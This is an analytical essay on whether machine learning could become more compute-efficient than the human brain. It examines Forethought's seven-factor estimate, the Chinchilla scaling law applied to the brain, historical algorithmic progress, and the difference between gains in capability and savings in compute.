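There is no obvious reason for progress to stop once machines match the brain's efficiency. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* describes an analogy by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who points out that a telescope forms images in the same way as the lens of an eye, but the two differ by so many orders of magnitude in every important respect that measuring one against the other is useless. Yudkowsky used this argument against forecasts that take the brain as their starting point, but it applies equally to the idea that machine learning will level off at the brain's efficiency.

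The human brain shows that its learning efficiency is possible, but not that it is the best possible. We would expect progress to stop near that level if evolution had brought learning close to a limit that applies to every learner. But a brain has to run on 20 watts, fit inside a skull and become useful within a few years of birth. Machines face different constraints, so it would be a coincidence if both reached their limits at the same number of operations.

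*Performance Trends in AI* (2017) observed that gains in image recognition were flattening as systems approached or passed human accuracy, while speech recognition, still far from human accuracy, was improving steadily. These results look like progress levelling off at the human level, but they measure accuracy, which has a maximum of 100 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu's data up to about 2022 show that the compute needed for a given accuracy on images kept falling.

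The limited supply of expert teaching material is a better reason to expect a slowdown near human skill. But even if systems never surpassed the best experts they learn from, the compute needed to match those experts could keep falling.

### How long other algorithms kept improving

Other algorithms have been in use long enough to show how often progress ends. Sherry and Thompson (2021) traced the history of 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* and found that about half had improved little or not at all, while roughly one in seven had improved enormously.

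Progress sometimes ends because algorithms approach a mathematical lower bound. Sorting a long list of n items by comparing two at a time takes at least roughly n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case, and methods close to that bound have existed since the 1940s. Nobody has proved a comparable bound for learning what an educated adult knows. If the existence proof is sound, any such bound must be at or below the human budget.

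In other fields, algorithmic progress has lasted a long time. The running time of the linear-programming software that Cotra cited halved about every 13 months for 21 years, a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold. That is almost six orders of magnitude, compared with four in the parity forecast. *The Colliding Exponentials of AI* reports that a 1994 desktop computer running modern algorithms could have matched Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

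Forecasters tend to cite such cases because progress was fast. Progress is less clear in pruning, which makes a neural network more efficient by removing connections it doesn't need. According to an article published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, Davis Blalock of MIT and his colleagues examined 81 pruning methods. The inventors of each method claimed it was better in some way, but they had rarely compared their methods properly. When Blalock's group tried to do so, it found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years.

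The half of Sherry and Thompson's algorithm families that hardly improved are a poor guide to machine learning, which has clearly been improving. It would be more useful to know how long rapid improvement in a field usually lasts. The linear-programming software shows that a gain of six orders of magnitude is possible, but a handful of successes can't show how common such gains are. The pruning results are mainly a reason to trust measurements by researchers who retrain old and new designs themselves, as Hernandez and Brown did, more than the gains that inventors report for their own designs.

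### The case for a jump

Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculations irrelevant. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argued that her assumptions implied the methods of 2021 were only about 50 times as efficient as those from before deep learning. If so, researchers should have been able to reproduce any achievement of deep learning with the older techniques and 50 times the compute, which he evidently thought they could not do. Alexander, who reviews the essay in *Biological Anchors*, takes the point to be that Cotra allowed for ordinary progress but not for a change of paradigm.

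A higher rate of progress wouldn't fully resolve this, because some older techniques might never reach the target with any amount of compute.

Deep learning is the best precedent for a jump. *Performance Trends in AI* describes it as a discontinuous advance in recognising images and speech, but attributes its importance to turning growing computer power into better performance on many problems. Parity with the brain instead requires a method that needs less compute.

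Byrnes expects a brain-like learning algorithm that needs little compute. If researchers discover how the brain's algorithm works, he sees a more than 25 percent chance that training a transformative system would cost less than $10 million. He also sees a more than 25 percent chance that large, well-tested systems would be in wide use within ten years of the discovery.

He bases the second estimate partly on the seven years deep learning took to go from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, with over a billion parameters, in 2019. He suggests that the engineering might take three to six years this time, since much of the existing software, hardware and expertise would carry over. On that estimate, even a sudden discovery would take years to produce a system with adult abilities, and forecasters would still have to guess when the discovery will come.

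So far, progress has been fairly smooth. As of February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten found no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted, and only two bends in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons around 2024, with the first reasoning models. But Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. Alexander thinks deep learning is succeeding early. If so, researchers have had less need for a new paradigm, and the lack of one is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

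A smooth trend can also hide a jump, as it did when the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of training runs. The next important method may arrive in the same way. But to close a gap of four orders of magnitude by itself, it would need an advantage almost thirty times as large as the Transformer's 352-fold gain, the largest single gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

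The chance of a jump matters most if ordinary progress is slow. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of finding a method that closes the whole gap. If required compute falls 6-fold a year, ordinary progress closes the gap in about five years, and the discovery has only a 23 percent chance of coming first. If progress depends on core learning methods that improve by 30 percent a year, closing the gap takes 35 years, and that chance rises to 83 percent.

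## How far learning could become more efficient than the brain

If the brain isn't at a limit, a machine could eventually learn more from 10^24 FLOP than a person does. In a Forethought study of AI systems that improve their own software, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective limit is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. The research system they imagine is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude below human learning, so its total room for improvement is the sum of the two gaps. They got the 4 to 10 estimate by multiplying seven guesses about how much better the brain's data and learning algorithm could be.

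### The seven factors

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000× |
| Only relevant experience | 3 to 10× |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100× |
| The best of the variation between people | 3 to 10× |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30× |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10× |
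| All seven multiplied | 7,000 to 9 × 10^13× |

The largest factor comes from how little experience the brain gets for its size. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, but in thirty years it takes in only about 10^9 data points if each second counts as one. Language models make the best use of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the brain gets about one data point for every 100,000 synapses. Forethought infers that a much smaller brain with more experience might have learned as much with far less computation. Animals don't live long enough to get that much experience.

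Much of a person's experience is also irrelevant to any one job. An expert in machine learning has spent at most eight hours a day on focused study, some of it on subjects like poetry and history. A machine could study all 24 hours, which gives the lower figure of three. This factor suits a system that only does AI research. It should be smaller for a system that has to match everything an educated adult can do, because that system has to learn the other subjects too.

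The study material could be better too. People learn faster from an outstanding teacher, and AI systems might write better courses than any teacher has written, with demonstrations of skills that no person has.

The factor for biological constraints covers three differences between brains and computers. Signals travel slowly between distant parts of a brain. A brain can't use the same connections in several places, whereas an image network can learn an edge detector once and apply it across a whole picture. Each synapse changes in response to nearby activity, while training software can calculate how every parameter contributed to the final error. Faster signals would reduce the time taken but not necessarily the number of operations, so the argument for needing fewer FLOP depends on the other two differences.

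To estimate from variation between people how much more efficient learning could become, Forethought imagines combining the most favourable gene variants to raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. It assumes that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 points, so a gain of 100 points is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation.

That conversion could be far off. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* derives a similar figure, up to 90 IQ points for ten times the compute, from the correlation between brain size and IQ. But it gives more weight to comparisons between successive AI models, which suggest that ten times the compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations of ability, or 18 IQ points. At that rate, 100 points would correspond to between five and six orders of magnitude instead of one. Redwood Research attaches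 very wide error bars to its figure.

The factor for better learning rules assumes that evolution missed better designs because it searches blindly. Forethought gives the example of a giraffe nerve that runs the length of the neck and back to reach a point close to where it starts. The brain's learning method also has to fit in the genome, whereas engineers can write a much longer program and put knowledge into it directly. Copies of an AI system could also share their internal states instead of coordinating through language, as people have to.

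Multiplying the seven lower figures gives just under four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the upper ones gives 14. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains appeared under more than one heading, so it cut the top of the range to 10 orders of magnitude.

It kept the lower end of its range at 4 orders of magnitude. The factors imply a higher figure, because all seven are unlikely to be at their minimum together. If they were independent, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, their product would fall between 7 and 11 orders of magnitude with about 80% probability. Overlap between the factors is a good reason for a lower estimate, but nobody has worked out how much lower it should be.

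### The brain as an undertrained model

The argument for the largest factor is a calculation, so it is easier to check than the arguments for the others. It treats the brain as a language model with too little training data for its size. With N = 10^14 parameters and D = 10^9 data points, the usual approximation of 6 × N × D gives a training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the human compute budget.

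The next step needs a scaling law. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted one, but its optimisation software stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph and obtained a better fit:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

For a model with the brain's dimensions, the size term is 0.0065 and the data term is 1.064. More than 99 percent of the reducible error therefore comes from a lack of data, and nearly all the parameters are wasted.

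The cheapest model with the same error has the smallest N × D for which the two terms still add up to 1.071. At that minimum, each term multiplied by its own exponent gives the same number:

0.3478 × (size term) = 0.3658 × (data term)

The size term is then 0.549 and the data term 0.522, so

N = (482.01 / 0.549)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 2.9 × 10^8

D = (2085.43 / 0.522)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.0 × 10^9

Training this model takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 49,000 times (4.7 orders of magnitude) less than training the brain-sized model. With DeepMind's original coefficients, the model has 350 million parameters and trains on 8.3 billion data points, and the reduction is 4.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought also reports 4.5, using code that Besiroglu wrote.

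In biological terms, the calculation recommends a brain with about 340,000 times fewer synapses and 220 years of experience.

However, developers have trained many models of this size, and none has learned what an educated adult knows. A model with 290 million parameters is less than a third the size of the largest GPT-2. A training run of 10^19 FLOP is no larger than those researchers used to compare old and new training data.

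The formula fails a second check. The whole 6 × 10^23 FLOP, used in the best proportions, would train a model with about 74 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is almost exactly Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters. By the formula, Chinchilla's reducible error is a seventh of the brain-sized model's, so it should have been far more capable than a person. But it answered 67.5 percent of the questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and could not have done most jobs.

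People clearly learn much more than a language model shaped like the brain would, so the formula does not describe brains. Such a model might still be as wasteful as the formula predicts.

This is not surprising, because the brain is far outside the range of the data behind it. DeepMind's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The brain has over 6,000 times as many synapses as the largest model had parameters, and it learns from a fifth of the smallest amount of data. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the least data for their size out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, while the brain has 0.00001 per synapse.

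A reply to *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* calls applying a rule about language models to people a "bizarre connection". A defender could answer that the brain follows a similar law with better constants, and that its size and experience are still badly out of balance. The size of the saving would then depend on how many tokens a second of sight, sound and touch counts as, which nobody knows. The table repeats the calculation with the newer fit and different values for that number.

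| Data points per second of experience | Saving from the best balance of size and data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49,000× |
| 10 | 4,600× |
| 100 | 450× |
| 1,000 | 50× |

Forethought's range of 10 to 100,000 covers all of these. But assuming 1,000 data points a second would also raise the estimate of the brain's training compute to 6 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual approximation. That is several hundred times the human budget, so the analogy would fail on compute instead.

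How much a large model wastes when trained on little data also depends on the training method. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that the Chinchilla law assumes every token is new. They add a term for the overfitting caused by repeated text, and find that strong weight decay reduces the term's coefficient by about 70 percent. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues that the Chinchilla law also predicts incorrectly when data is scarce and compute is plentiful. It proposes a law in which the bottleneck is whichever is scarcer, parameters or data.

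The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists people's ability to learn from so little data among its unsolved puzzles. The brain's size may be part of the explanation. If so, removing most of its synapses would make it a worse learner, and the synapses that seem wasted would help it learn from little data.

There is still some reason to think the brain is larger than it would be if only computation mattered. Doubling a neural network's training data takes as much compute as doubling its parameters. But an animal with a childhood twice as long is more likely to die before it reproduces, which is probably a much greater disadvantage than having a somewhat larger brain. This makes a saving plausible, but it doesn't establish whether the factor is 2 or 100,000. The other six factors multiply to between about 700 and 900,000,000, or roughly three to nine orders of magnitude.

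### Guesses, overlaps and precedents

The other six factors rest on judgment. Davidson has explained that he asked various people how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the results. One critic asked why better learning rules should improve efficiency by 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, when no known physical limit rules out the larger numbers. Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded. He had added it because a reviewer pointed out that there might be further fundamental improvements, and leaving it out would have biased the estimate downwards.

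Lukas Finnveden, who also commented on the study, thinks the range is too narrow. He does not consider 14 orders of magnitude extreme for the limits of what arbitrarily advanced technology could do. Davidson accepted that a wider range was reasonable and reran his model with a maximum of 16 orders beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of at least ten years of AI progress within a year rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15 percent. The chance of at least three years of progress within a year hardly changed, because that much progress would fall well short of either limit.

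Double counting, on the other hand, would make the combined estimate too high. Someone with excellent teaching material needs less of it, so the gains from better data and from more data partly overlap. The genes that make some people more intelligent may work by giving them larger brains or better learning rules, which are already counted as separate factors. And if a better learning rule is one that a synapse can't carry out, the same improvement is counted both as an escape from biological limits and as a better rule.

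Early childhood may limit the gains from better data. One critic argues that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a basic model of the world, and that evolution has already made the first couple of years of this very efficient. If two of the thirty years can't be improved, total learning can become at most 15 times as efficient, even if the other 28 needed no computation. Forethought's factors for relevance and teaching material together allow a gain of up to 3,000 times.

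This argument's weak point is its assumption that evolution left no room for improvement. Natural selection made infants good learners for creatures with their brains, but a different algorithm might learn the same things with less computation. Other commenters doubt that most of the valuable learning happens so early. Davidson replied that the objection also does not address the imbalance between synapses and data.

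Coordination doesn't belong in the product if the question is how efficiently one system learns. Copies that exchange internal states could achieve more as a team, and they could finish learning sooner by dividing up the material. But each thing they learn still takes computation, and a single system trained with 10^24 FLOP gains nothing from better coordination between copies. Leaving out coordination lowers the estimate by half to one order of magnitude.

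Forethought itself notes one reason for scepticism, that nobody has recorded gains in training efficiency anywhere near this large. Even linear-programming software, which gained almost six orders of magnitude, reached only the lower part of the range.

Finnveden's example is the cost of transistors, which fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005, though he admits he picked a favourable case. Davidson replies that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. For a technology that starts level with the brain, he suggests looking at energy efficiency. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Landauer's principle would allow about 3 × 10^19, if each FLOP erases ten bits. That is nearly six orders of magnitude above the brain, which is within Forethought's range for learning. The comparison shows that nature can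 fall that far short of a physical limit, but learning is a different problem and has no known limit of this kind.

### Why a gain in capability may not save compute

Forethought's range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude describes how much more a system could learn with a fixed amount of training compute. Redwood Research speculates that once AI systems match the best human experts, each tenfold increase in effective compute could give a developer three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more capable. At that rate, four orders of magnitude, the low end of Forethought's range, would give about 80 times as many copies, each 2.4 times as fast and almost five standard deviations more capable.

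None of this implies that a developer could train a system with ordinary adult abilities for 10,000 times less compute than a person uses. The two kinds of gain can differ a great deal if better methods have steeper scaling laws. Suppose that an old and a new method perform equally well at some amount of compute, and that a training run uses x orders of magnitude more than that. If the new method's exponent is k times the old one's, the gains in orders of magnitude are

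gain in effective compute at fixed training compute = x × (k − 1)

saving in training compute at fixed capability = x × (1 − 1/k)

For example, suppose the two methods break even at 10^16 FLOP and the run uses 10^24, so that x is 8. With k = 2, the new method does as well as the old one would with 10^32 FLOP, a gain of eight orders of magnitude. But it needs 10^20 FLOP to match what the old method learns from 10^24, a saving of four orders. The gain in effective compute has no upper limit as k rises, while the saving cannot exceed eight orders, because the new method has no advantage below the break-even point. In this example, Forethought's range of 4 to 10 orders would correspond to savings of about 2.7 to 4.4 orders. The choice of 10^16 is arbitrary, but the gain and the saving would differ wherever the lines crossed.

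There is a little evidence that methods behave this way. In the experiments for *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, techniques that depend on large amounts of compute made small models worse, and matched the older methods only as the models grew. In the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers says that their model treats compute and better algorithms as substitutes. He expects this assumption to fail when a system has a great deal of one and very little of the other, but the data contain too few unusual cases to test that.

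Forethought's largest factor, from the Chinchilla calculation, also measures how much less compute is needed to reach the same error, whereas its final range is supposed to describe gains in capability.

The same problem affects the total in Forethought's earlier note on physical limits. Forethought added the 5 orders of magnitude between a 10^29 FLOP model and human learning to the 4 to 10 beyond human learning, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12. The first 5 are a reduction in the compute needed for human abilities, and the rest are gains in capability. Adding them assumes that an order of magnitude is worth the same in both cases.

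Some savings are impossible for a system that has to learn from experience. Ten orders of magnitude below the human budget is 10^14 FLOP, about as much computation as a brain performs in a tenth of a second. A model trained with that much computation on the 100 million words that a child may hear by age 13 could have only about 125,000 parameters, by the usual approximation. Four orders below the budget is 10^20 FLOP, enough to train a model with 125 billion parameters on the same words. Nobody knows how to train an adult-level system with that little computation, but this arithmetic doesn't show that it's impossible.

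A developer could get below any such minimum by writing knowledge directly into the system, as Forethought suggests engineers might do with better learning rules. Taken far enough, this would reduce training compute to almost nothing, as copying a finished model does. But the system would have learned very little itself, and someone else would have had to do the learning first.
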